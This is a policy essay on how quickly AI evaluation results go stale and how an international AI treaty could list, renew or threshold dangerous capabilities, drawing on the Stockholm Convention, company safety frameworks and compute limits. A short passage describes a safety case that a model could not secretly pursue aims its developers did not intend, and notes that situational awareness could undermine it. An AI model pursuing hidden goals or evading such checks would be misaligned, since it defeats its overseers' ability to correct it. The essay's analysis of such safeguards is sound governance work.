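|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 25 | 395 days |
| Preprints (papers posted before peer review) | 14 | 56 days |
| Laboratory report | 1 | 49 days |
| All | 40 | 281 days |

The spread was wide. In a quarter of the records the newest model was no more than about 75 days old, in another quarter it was at least 478, and the extremes were 11 and 939. One journal published a paper three days after accepting it, but the newest model in the paper was still about 287 days old. Preprints generally tested newer models, but in three that went online on 15 July 2026, the newest model in each was between 455 and 722 days old.

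In 35 of the 40 records, the developer of at least one tested model had already released a successor. Only seven records identified a model precisely enough to show which version the researchers had used. In three records, the researchers clearly repeated some or all of their tests on a successor, and in one more they added a late check on a newer model without presenting it as an update.

Iacono cautions that his counts describe these 40 records and don't estimate the age of AI research in general. He chose the records by hand for variety, had no fixed search terms and coded them alone, and he produced the paper in two days with heavy use of an AI model. All 40 records include an OpenAI system, which may reflect how he searched. An older model also doesn't make a result wrong, since a newer one may do no better on the task, and despite his title he estimates no rate of decay. If anything,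 his measure makes the records look more current than they are, because it uses the newest model in each even where the main analysis used an older one. He cites a much larger audit, *Frontier Lag* by Gringras and Salahshoor, which covered more than 18,000 records. *Frontier Lag* also found a substantial gap between the models that researchers tested and the best ones available, along with frequent claims about "AI" in general.

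Iacono's main interest is in that last habit. An experiment can stay valid, he writes, "while the sentence outgrows it". He proposes a table of which claims are likely to outgrow their evidence soonest:

| Type of claim | Examples | How fast it is likely to age | What researchers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Accuracy, leaderboard position, statements that AI can or cannot do something | Fast, after a major successor or a change in the test set-up | Date the claim, note newer models, retest if the conclusion might move |
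| Behaviour of a deployed system | Refusals, tool use, speed, cost | Fast, when the product or its rules change | Report the full configuration and say what change would matter |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Kinds of failure, effects of prompting | Varies; a pattern may persist while the score changes | Retest typical failures and say which mechanism should carry over |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, workflow | Often slower | Check whether the effect depends on the model's ability |

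Nobody has validated the table, and Iacono says that it is not an expiry schedule. Its first row also combines two kinds of claim that a treaty committee should keep separate. Claims that AI cannot do a task, or that a particular model is the best at it, go out of date quickly. A listing needs the other kind, a claim that an AI system has done the task, which does not go out of date in the same way.

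Iacono's most practical suggestion for a committee is what he calls a sentinel bridge. Researchers choose in advance a small set of cases that could change the conclusion, such as the hardest items or those closest to a threshold, and run only these on a successor model. A committee could ask for this rerun shortly before a vote without reopening the whole dossier. As Iacono says, it is still an open question whether a small rerun reliably predicts the result of a full one.

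### Margins below the threshold

A listing can rest on positive findings, but a decision not to list something, or a ruling that a particular model falls outside an entry, rests on negative ones. Most of the remaining tools are ways to make a negative finding last a little longer.

One way to make evidence last longer is to act before a system reaches the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous levels, which it calls "critical capability levels". A model is supposed to trigger an alert if it might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, so a finding that it is below the alert threshold should hold until then. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes a safety margin in its risk tiers.

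The margin needed depends on how fast capability grows and how long it is until the next test. If capability doubles every d months and testers return after T months, the alert level has to be lower than the critical level by a factor of 2^(T/d). Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete intrusion tasks that take a human expert 40 hours, and that this length doubles every six months. With a test every six months, the alert should be set at 20 hours. With a test every four years, it should be set at 40 hours divided by 2⁸, or about nine minutes, and nearly every AI system on sale might set it off. A margin can therefore cover the gap between two company tests, but not the time a Stockholm-style review takes.

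Google DeepMind also tries to make each test result last longer. Its evaluators aim to give the model the tools and computing power that people are likely to use with it later, so that a failure is stronger evidence than a failure by the model alone. The company may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress is shrinking its safety buffer. It may also adjust a threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the threshold was too cautious, but it lets the company change the threshold for a model it wants to release. A treaty would have to give that power to somebody else.

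### Retest dates and conditions that void a result

Under its July policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier. It adds an analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it finds that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those models, through misaligned behaviour or by automating research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

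Google DeepMind schedules its tests mainly around events rather than dates. It checks versions of a model for new abilities when a late round of training ends, and repeats the full assessment if the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. OpenAI has built automated tests that it can run every time it improves its models, and it also uses slower investigations by experts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the non-profit evaluator METR, counts nine company policies that address how often to test.

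If the treaty's conference met every two years, Anthropic would publish four to eight risk reports between meetings. There would then be fresh evidence, if the treaty allowed its use. But Anthropic publishes these reports under voluntary policies, and it decides for itself whether a new model is "significantly more capable". A committee that relied on the reports would also be relying on that judgement.

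A date alone is a blunt instrument, since a result can become worthless the day after a test or stay good for years. Srivastava's November 2026 proposal combines dates with conditions. In his "evidence validity register", each result has a review date, sometimes a final expiry date, and a list of the parts of the system on which it depends, such as the model, the tools and the safeguards. When one of those parts changes, the effect depends on how much the result relied on it and how large the change was:

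| The result's reliance on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the result still holds. If a result becomes invalid, the claim it supported goes back to "unresolved", which nobody may read as "safe". An approval may not outlast the final expiry date of the evidence it depends on.

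In a treaty, rules like these would deal with one of the worst cases, in which a committee refuses to list a capability in 2027 for lack of evidence and a model acquires it in 2028. The refusal would expire when the evidence behind it did. The file would then be marked "unresolved", and no government could cite the refusal as a finding that the capability was harmless.

Srivastava presents this as an untested proposal with illustrative defaults, and his worked example is a made-up AI agent that issues refunds. He also designed it for an organisation that runs one system and knows when it changes. A claim that no AI system can do something depends on every model in the world, so each release by any developer could count as a major change to a critical part. At thirty releases a year, the committee would do little but retest unless it had a way to tell which releases matter. The register also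 doesn't model what happens when many small patches add up to a large change.

The same question comes up with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers obtain a stated and justified period of validity for such an argument. DeepMind's case held that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers had not intended. Google assumed, in its published description of the model, that if a model stayed below the alert threshold, no model the company developed before the next regular test would reach the critical level. But some abilities that would undermine the case, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, and the reviewers pointed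 out that the developer was working to increase them. They wanted the case to specify what behaviour would make it invalid.

### Scales that join many benchmarks

One way to pick out the releases that matter is to place all models on a single scale that lasts longer than the individual benchmarks, as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index does. The method comes from the statistics of school exams, where examiners have long needed to compare pupils who took different tests.

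Each model gets a number C for its ability, and each benchmark gets a number D for its difficulty. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a describes how steeply scores rise with ability on that benchmark. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores on record.

Suppose a is 1 throughout and an easy benchmark has difficulty 0. An old model scores 88 per cent on it, so its ability is 2. A later model scores 95 per cent on the same benchmark, so its ability is 3. It also scores 50 per cent on a harder benchmark, which must have difficulty 3. A third model is tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 73 per cent, so its ability is 4. The oldest and newest models were never tested on the same benchmark, and the oldest may no longer exist, but the scale still places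 them two units apart.

A committee could use this as a trigger for new tests. It might treat its negative findings on intrusion as valid until some model scored a fixed distance above the best one tested. Anthropic already relies on a related idea. One of its thresholds for automated research depends on whether AI's "aggregate capabilities" are advancing at twice the expected rate, which nobody could judge without some combined measure.

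A joined scale would be much less suitable as the wording of a listing. A general index averages results across mathematics, programming and other subjects, so two models with the same score can differ widely in what they can do to a company's network. A scale made only from intrusion benchmarks would measure that danger more directly, but it would need several good benchmarks and enough overlap among the models tested on them. Adding new benchmarks can also change the scores of past models, so a developer's product could cross a legal threshold without having changed.

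### Harmless systems in a broad class

The longest-lasting wording is usually the broadest, but a broad class can include systems that pose no danger. An entry for "AI systems that can write code to exploit a security flaw" might never go out of date, but it would cover ordinary programming assistants, including many whose exploits would fail against any serious defence. The positive finding behind the entry proves only that at least one system in the class is dangerous.

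Chemists face this problem too, but they can sort substances by their structure. When the Stockholm committee discussed the brominated dioxins, several participants wanted to keep only the variants with four to eight halogen atoms, a number any competent laboratory can determine. No comparable feature separates AI models that can break into networks from those that can't. To exempt a harmless system, somebody has to test it and watch it fail to break in, which produces a negative finding.

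States would therefore still use short-lived evidence when they apply the treaty, but it is better suited to that stage than to the annex. A negative finding in the annex would have to hold for every AI system in the world through years of review, whereas an exemption concerns one known model, and its developer can repeat the test when the model changes. The objection still applies to cost, because a large company can afford to test each release but a university group or a small firm may not be able to. In its proposed rules for the industry, Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models and that regulators should try to spare smaller developers. A treaty could do the same, though somebody would have to decide which models belong in the same category.

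### Models that nobody can run any more

A party that doubts a finding about chlorpyrifos can buy some and repeat the experiment, but a tested AI model may no longer be available. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) examines 22 cases in which one of three providers retired a model. The median time from release to retirement was 16.4 months, the shortest was just under four, and 17 of the 22 models were gone within two years. Given the 395 days that Iacono found for journal articles, a committee that opened a typical article on the day of publication might have three or four months left to check it. The two samples are small and cover different models, so this estimate is rough.

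The obvious substitute is the replacement the provider recommends, but it may behave quite differently. Ku and Siddiqui compared answers to 50 cases in which a model had to approve or decline something. Groq, a company that hosts other developers' models, recommended OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to users of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the two models gave different answers in 19 cases, or 38 per cent. Chance variation is unlikely to explain this, because when the researchers ran four models three times on every case, a model's answers varied in only 4 of the 200 combinations of model and case. But the two models ran under different settings, and the researchers paired them only after collecting the answers, so some of the gap may come from the set-up.

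The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents for ten years and, in most cases, to keep logs under their control for at least six months. Ku and Siddiqui point out that neither rule requires anyone to keep the model itself in working order.

How much this matters depends again on the kind of finding. For a capability listing, the committee doesn't need the old model if a current one can do the same thing, and a quick test would usually show whether one can. It is harder when no other model has yet repeated the original success and a government says it was a fluke or a fault in the test. Records of every attempt would help, because experts could check from a log whether the model really reached the server, though they couldn't tell from it whether the model would do so again.

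A developer may keep a model's weights after retiring it from public service, and the model sometimes remains available elsewhere. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own service in February 2026, but Google's cloud offered it for longer. Retirement is hardly a problem for models with published weights, because anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy. For other models, a treaty could require developers to keep a model in working order until the Conference has voted on any proposal that cites it. A developer whose model can break into well-defended networks would then have to guard the weights for four years or more after it stopped earning anything from them.

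## The case for a faster or continuous procedure

Developers would have to guard a retired model for four years only because the committee takes four years to decide. Supporters of a faster procedure want to shorten that time. They argue that governments can choose quicker treaty rules, while nobody can do much about how fast AI systems improve. If a finding holds for six months, they say, it should be possible to change the law within that time, and again when a new finding arrives.

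### Where the time goes

Chlorpyrifos took about 57 months to get from the screening decision in January 2022 to a binding rule, if the listing entered into force around October 2026. The expert review took 32 of those months. The other 25 were spent waiting on legal steps, with eight months until the Conference met and about 17 for the depositary's notice and the year that follows it. Much of the expert review was also waiting, because a committee that meets once a year can finish at most one stage per meeting.

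Treaty drafters have five main ways to save time, and treaties in other fields already use versions of most of them.

| Option | How it works | What it would have saved for chlorpyrifos |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit acceptance | A change binds every party that does not object before a deadline | Little for most parties, which already have this rule; a 90-day deadline instead of a year would save nine months |
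| Provisional listing | Temporary controls apply while the full review continues | Up to 57 months, if the controls began at screening |
| A technical body with power to amend the list | Experts or a small council decide without a vote of all parties | The eight months before the Conference met |
| Decisions between meetings | Members vote in writing or hold special sessions | Much of the waiting between yearly committee meetings, and the wait for the Conference |
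| Entries that lapse unless renewed | Each listing has an end date | Nothing before the listing; it limits how long an outdated entry can stay in force |

Tacit acceptance matters most for parties that would otherwise have to ratify each change, as Canada does under the Stockholm Convention. An AI treaty without an opt-in clause would avoid delays like Canada's eleven-year wait, but would lose governments that insist on one.

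Making decisions between meetings is the easiest of the five to set up, since it takes little more than a secure way to vote. But it can't settle a real disagreement. If the Stockholm committee had met every month, the members who held up the decision on the brominated dioxins could have asked for the same missing studies each time.

Provisional listing would save the most time, but it would also do the most damage if the committee were wrong. If Wania and McLachlan are right that the Stockholm screening stage filters out little, provisional listing at that stage would mean listing nearly everything proposed.

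The threshold W / (W + M), where W is the harm from a wrong listing and M is the harm from a missed one, shows when provisional controls make sense. Suppose a wrong listing does one unit of harm a month, and a missed one does 48 units over a four-year review. Over the full four years the two harms are equal, so the threshold is 50 per cent. Now suppose a developer is about to publish the model's weights. All 48 units of harm may become unavoidable within the month, while a month of mistaken controls does one unit of harm, so the threshold drops to 1/49, or about 2 per cent. If nothing irreversible is about to happen, a month without controls also does only about one unit of harm, and the threshold returns to 50 per cent. So there is a good case for provisional controls just before an irreversible step, but a much weaker one for applying them to every proposal that passes screening.

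### Renewing the list

Under the Stockholm Convention, an entry stays until the parties agree to remove it. If entries had end dates, each would lapse unless someone acted to keep it, so those that name last year's benchmark would drop off the list by default.

The voting rule for renewals then matters a great deal. If a treaty had 186 parties, all of them voted, and both adopting and renewing a listing took three quarters of the vote, 47 governments could end any entry. Opponents who had lost the original vote would get another chance every two years. A treaty could prevent this by letting an entry continue unless a majority voted to end it, or by making it lapse only if nobody had retested the capability. The second rule fits the purpose better, because the evidence goes out of date.

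Renewal also takes work. A body that completes r reviews a year, with entries that expire after L years, can keep at most r × L entries in force. The Stockholm committee recommended 22 pollutants in its first 21 yearly meetings, or about one a year. At that pace, a committee whose entries lasted two years could keep only two in force. Keeping ten in force would take five reviews a year, so renewals would have to take far less work than first reviews. If it works, Iacono's sentinel bridge would be one way to reduce that work, by rerunning only the few cases most likely to change the conclusion.

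Frequent renewal could reduce last-minute requests for exemptions. Governments that made such requests for chlorpyrifos knew that the next Conference was two years away. If parties could request an exemption in any month, and experts examined each request before anyone voted, a government would have less excuse for bringing an unexamined request to the final session, though some might still prefer to for the same reasons they do now.

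The options could save years if combined. Suppose that in December 2026 a party proposed listing autonomous network intrusion. A standing body might screen the proposal within a month and apply provisional controls in January 2027. If the full review took until the end of the year, the parties could vote in writing in January 2028, and the listing would bind them in April, after a 90-day period for objections. If the process took as long as it did for chlorpyrifos, the listing would bind them at the end of 2031 or later. This timetable is invented, and it assumes that experts can do in 11 months what took the Stockholm committee 32.

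### The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

One published draft treaty would move much faster than that. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and that governments should prevent anyone from building it. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which shows what such a ban might look like in law. Its drafters call it illustrative and say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law.

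The draft limits training, computing hardware and research rather than listing dangerous capabilities, but its rules for changing those limits would suit a capability list equally well. Article III creates an agency with three organs. All parties sit in the Conference, which meets at least once a year. The 15-member Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by the Conference. The Technical Secretariat does the expert work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints and can dismiss.

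Article III and If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV*, which covers revision, provide four routes for a change:

| What changes | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training, on the size of chip clusters or on research, if inaction poses a security risk | The Director-General alone, then the Council by majority | Immediate; lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves |
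| Other technical definitions and methods | The Secretariat proposes and the Council approves by majority | The Council seeks consensus for 24 hours, then votes |
| Annexes | The Conference, on the Council's recommendation | Until the next yearly or special session |
| The purpose of an article, or the voting rules | All parties, with none against | 90 days if the Council recommends the change; otherwise until every party has accepted it |

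The first row combines three of the options for speed. A technical body changes the rule between meetings, and the change expires unless a political body confirms it. A threshold could change on the day a worrying test result came in. The last row is a form of tacit acceptance, because silence for 90 days counts as agreement.

The Council's voting rules let six of its 15 members tighten a limit for every party in the world. A quorum is two thirds of the members, or ten, and a change passes with a majority of those present and voting. The ten elected members can form a quorum by themselves, so the six need not include the United States, China or any other permanent member. Six members could also end an emergency change by boycotting the meeting. The Council would then have no quorum, and the change would lapse on the thirtieth day even if the other nine all supported it. However, Article III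 doesn't stop the Director-General from issuing the same change again the next morning.

Oddly, the draft also requires two thirds of the Council to approve an exception to the training limits, for example for self-driving vehicles or medical technology, but only a simple majority to raise the general limit, which could allow far more training. It reverses the usual treaty structure too, since the Council can change numbers in the main articles within days, while a change to an annex has to wait for the Conference. The drafters put the numbers in the articles for clarity and expect that a real treaty might keep them elsewhere, so negotiators could easily fix this structure.

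### How tests would change the limits

Article XIII of *If Anyone Builds It* lets the agency require evaluations of any model that a developer declares and trains within the limits. Agency officials run the tests, at the agency's facilities or on computers it monitors, and the results help it judge whether the limits need revising. The agency chooses the methods and may update them, so replacing a saturated benchmark would not require a vote.

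The arrangement makes good use of positive findings, because one sound test that finds a dangerous ability in a model trained within the limits is enough to show that the limits are too loose. Loosening a limit is harder to justify. It requires a claim that no larger model would be dangerous, but the agency would have tested only models that the current limit allows.

The agency could also act without changing any rule. Under Article IV, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities during a training run, it can order a pause in that run or in a whole class of runs. Runs in the range that developers must report in advance are approved automatically if the agency does not reply within 30 days. But the agency can extend that deadline as often as it likes, and a party that objects can appeal to the Director-General or the Council.

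This speed depends on trust in one institution, because the same agency picks the tests, runs them, interprets the results and proposes the change. Other governments may learn which tests it ran and may receive a summary, but they get no access to a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. The limit exists because copies of a dangerous model should not be passed around 15 capitals. Still, a Council member who doubts a result would have 30 days to decide and no way to repeat the experiment, whereas Stockholm's members can at least argue over studies they have all read.

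The drafters write that world leaders may hesitate to hand this much power to technical experts, while experts may not trust politicians to settle difficult technical questions or to adapt quickly enough. One alternative in If Anyone Builds It is to use different procedures for different definitions, depending on how much each one matters and how quickly technology might overtake it. This would work well for small, urgent corrections, which experts could make alone, and for large changes that can wait for governments. But it doesn't settle how to handle changes that are both large and urgent, as listing a new dangerous capability often would be.

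### Other proposals for an AI treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares both work, soon produced a version with a very different council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary*, those two countries would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, and they would decide by unanimous consensus. The Council could act in an afternoon if both governments agreed, but either could block any action that depended on it, and an emergency measure that needed the Council's confirmation would lapse if one of them withheld its vote.

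The two designs protect different governments. Under the book's design, the United States and China could both be outvoted, so it is hard to imagine either of them signing. Under the later design, neither can be outvoted, but the other coalition members have no vote on decisions they depend on, at least until the Council grows.

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, also argue that technology executives' warnings demand urgent international legal work to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is rational for both the United States and China. Just Security then published a model for governing the frontier in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026). If restraint is rational because of what each side gets in return, the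 procedure for revising the treaty is part of the bargain. A government that has accepted a limit on those terms will want to know who can change the limit and whether its rival has more influence over changes than it does.

Some proposals would let institutions make quick decisions without amending the treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends strict oversight of all development above a compute threshold, with a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. Such a rule requires no new listings, because the institutes apply a general standard to each model based on tests of that model. The test results only have to remain valid until the institutes decide. The drawback is that the institutes also decide what "unacceptable" means, so a government that would never delegate the power to amend a list might be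 delegating just as much power this way.

A 2026 post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog also proposes an institution. It takes up China's July 2025 proposal for a world AI organisation and argues for a treaty-based body with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. How much time such a body would save depends on whether its standards bind states directly or only after each state adopts them.

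Other legal scholars propose more traditional treaties. Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, want a binding treaty with tiered obligations, separate annexes for different sectors and a Global AI Observatory. Separate annexes might allow a fast procedure for intrusion tools and a slower one for medical systems, for example. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a framework convention, a broad treaty that states fill in over time, with specific obligations from the start on issues where they already agree. States usually add the detail through protocols that each government ratifies separately. This ensures very strong consent but makes changes very slow, unless the convention also has annexes that its parties can amend by a simpler procedure.

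Whichever form they choose, drafters have to plan for rules that stop working. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* describes a "governance misspecification problem", in which a rule relies on a proxy, such as a compute threshold, that stops serving its purpose because of careless drafting or unforeseen technology. Faster amendment helps with unforeseen technology but may not help much with careless drafting, and a body that revises its list every month will probably draft less carefully than one that takes four years.

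### Evidence that does not wait for a proposal

A quick vote is of little use if experts need two years to gather the evidence. The Stockholm committee took 21 months to go from screening chlorpyrifos to agreeing on a risk profile. A standing scientific body could shorten that stage by following the whole field, so that much of a profile would exist before any government made a proposal. The body would need no power over the list, and states could set one up without agreeing on a treaty first, as they have already done twice.

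The older of the two is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries back it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In October and November 2025 the writers also published two short "Key Updates", one on capabilities and one on safeguards, because they judged the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. A committee could use the same pattern, with a full assessment every year and a short supplement when something important changes.

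The newer body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve as individuals. Its mandate is to write one summary report a year that informs policy without prescribing it. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. The next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and the panel also plans thematic briefs on emerging or fast-moving issues.

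The two Dialogues are ten months apart. At thirty notable models a year, about 25 will appear in that time, so the briefs may matter more to a listing committee than the annual report does. The report covers seven areas, including education, economics, human rights and child safety, so only part of it could support a decision on network intrusion. Because the panel's task is to bring together existing research, its work is also subject to the delays that Iacono measured.

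Fresher information would have to come from developers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for American law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require them to file confidential quarterly disclosures on how far AI automates their own research, and to report any material change within four business days. ARI considers automated AI research the capability most likely to make development outpace any fixed cycle for reviewing standards. A treaty body with access to reports like these could decide when to retest an entry instead of waiting for the next scheduled date. Governments might be unwilling to share the reports, since they would describe the industry's most valuable research.

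It makes sense to keep the scientific panel separate from the body that amends the list. If a sentence in a scientific report automatically triggered controls, governments and companies with an interest would fight over that sentence, and the panel might soften it to avoid the dispute. A panel that only describes the evidence can be blunt. Another body then has to decide whether to amend the list, which takes time, but a council that meets at short notice could do it in weeks.

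### Rules that a state did not vote for

The main objection to a faster or continuous procedure is about consent. Governments join treaties because they know what they are agreeing to, and a government that agreed to control three capabilities may have to control nine a few years later, despite its objections. It might refuse to comply, or it might anticipate this and never join.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment by default does not bind a party that has not accepted it, but a treaty can provide otherwise. A state that ratifies a treaty with a fast amendment procedure consents to that procedure and so accepts its results in advance.

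That answer is formally complete but politically inadequate, because a parliament that ratified such a treaty in 2028 could not know what it would require in 2032. National courts may also refuse to enforce later changes. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that American judges could not enforce as law the decisions that parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, had made after the United States ratified it. The court ruled this way partly because it doubted that Congress could give such power to an international body. A legislature can reduce the problem by having a national regulator adopt each change under existing powers. But this takes time, and a 30-day international emergency measure could expire before the regulator finished.

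Drafters have three further ways to reassure governments, and the book's treaty uses some version of each.

A treaty can limit what its technical body may change. Article XIV lets the Secretariat and Council alter definitions and methods, but requires a full amendment for "fundamental revisions" of purpose. However, changing a number can matter more than changing a purpose. If the Council cut the training limit to a hundredth of its present value, the article's purpose would stay the same, but many more developers would be breaking the law. Article XIV doesn't say who decides whether a change is fundamental. A firmer limit would cap how far the technical body can move a threshold, for example to a factor of two in a year. For a list of capabilities, the equivalent might be to let the body reword existing entries but leave new ones to the Conference.

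They can also give governments a right to object. Under the Stockholm Convention, an objection exempts only the party that makes it. That is tolerable for a pesticide, since a ban in 185 countries still achieves most of the benefit, but much less so for AI if the objector is the United States or China. In the book's treaty, one party's objection to an amendment blocks it for everyone. If 186 parties each had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting, an amendment would survive the 90 days with probability 0.99¹⁸⁶, or about 15 per cent. A compromise would block a change only if a set number of parties objected, or only if the objectors included a certain share of the world's AI computing power. The second version would reassure the governments whose consent matters most, but the others would see that their objections carried less weight. For changes that the Council can make by majority,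 Articles III and XIV give an outvoted party no right to opt out.

Finally, a political body can confirm the decision afterwards. The Director-General's emergency changes need the Council's approval within 30 days, and a more cautious treaty could also require the whole Conference to approve them at its next session. This may be the most promising of the three, because the experts can act immediately and governments still make the final decision. However, confirmation only works well if the parties can undo what happened in the meantime. A developer that pauses a training run for a month can restart it, at some expense. But if the Director-General lets a developer publish a model's weights and the Council overrules that decision three weeks later, copies of the model will already be all over the world.

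## The case for a treaty that does not rest on evaluation results

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so treaty duties that depend on a test result will sometimes take effect too late, even if the treaty's council can meet within a day. Some researchers conclude that the duties should not depend on evaluations. Some of them would tie the duties to things that inspectors can count, such as the computation used to train a model or the number of chips in a building. Others would put only general duties and institutions in the treaty and leave the list to national regulators or later agreements.

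Evaluations have problems besides how quickly their results go out of date. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that they cannot certify a system as safe. The paper also cites Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon.

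This seems to reverse the rule that positive findings are stronger evidence than negative ones because Righetti is discussing a different sort of test. Passing a quiz is far easier than causing the harm it is a proxy for, whereas breaking into a realistic network is close to the harm itself. Righetti wants tests hard enough to persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. These would provide better evidence but would probably take longer to run.

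### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models, two numbers give a good estimate. Each time the model reads a token (a word or part of a word), it performs about two operations per parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Working out how to adjust those parameters takes about four more. So

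training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues use in their proposal for an agreement to prevent premature superintelligence.

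An inspector can check such a figure against the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them need at least a week for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. Chips can calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer could dispute what counts as one operation. Scher and colleagues avoid this dispute by counting either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

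Unlike a test score, compute doesn't depend on who wrote the prompts or which tools the testers connected, and a developer can estimate it before training begins.

### The limits in the November 2025 proposal

| What inspectors count | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
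| Any training run below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs advance notice and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Smaller training runs | Up to 10²² FLOP | No notice or approval |
| Chips in one place or network | More than 16 H100s' worth, about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

The book's draft treaty sets the same training limits in Article IV but does not give American and Chinese inspectors a veto over each run.

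Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their ban starts slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. They did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with the methods of the time, but wanted a margin in case methods improved. They also think a numerical limit prevents arguments over wording, and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

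A numerical limit makes it clear whether a particular run is over it, but negotiators still have to decide where to set it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews proposals that would begin regulation at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, and California's vetoed SB 1047 both used 10²⁶.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

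*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which models that cross a compute threshold would face scrutiny instead of a ban. The Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch group behind the plan, says in its summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, that national AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it. The institutes could add other measures if compute alone proved too crude. Public bodies would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management.

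The two plans therefore use the same number for different purposes. Scher and colleagues' agreement would ban harmless models if its 10²⁴ threshold were too low and permit dangerous ones if it were too high. An institute could set a low threshold with less risk, because a harmless model above it would have to be audited but could then go ahead. The duties to report and to accept an audit would not depend on any test result, so they would remain in force when a benchmark became obsolete. The institutes' power to pause development would still depend on evaluations.

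It also matters who sets the number. Under the November 2025 proposal, the American and Chinese governments each have a veto. The conditional treaty relies on the institutes. China had no official national institute when the paper came out in March 2025, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that did similar work. An institute may also be unable to run the most sensitive tests on another country's models, and would then have to take the results on trust.

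### How a compute threshold ages

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, as training methods improve. Suppose that in November 2025 it took exactly 10²⁴ operations to train a model with some dangerous ability. After t years it would take 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ:

| Time since November 2025 | Compute needed for the same ability |
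|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 years | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 4 years and 2 months | 10²², where the duty to notify ends |

At that point a group with 16 H100s, the largest cluster the agreement leaves unmonitored, could train the model in just over a week without telling anyone. To prevent this, the chip limit would have to shrink at the same rate as the training limit, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues worry that governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they don't consider clearly possible or desirable.

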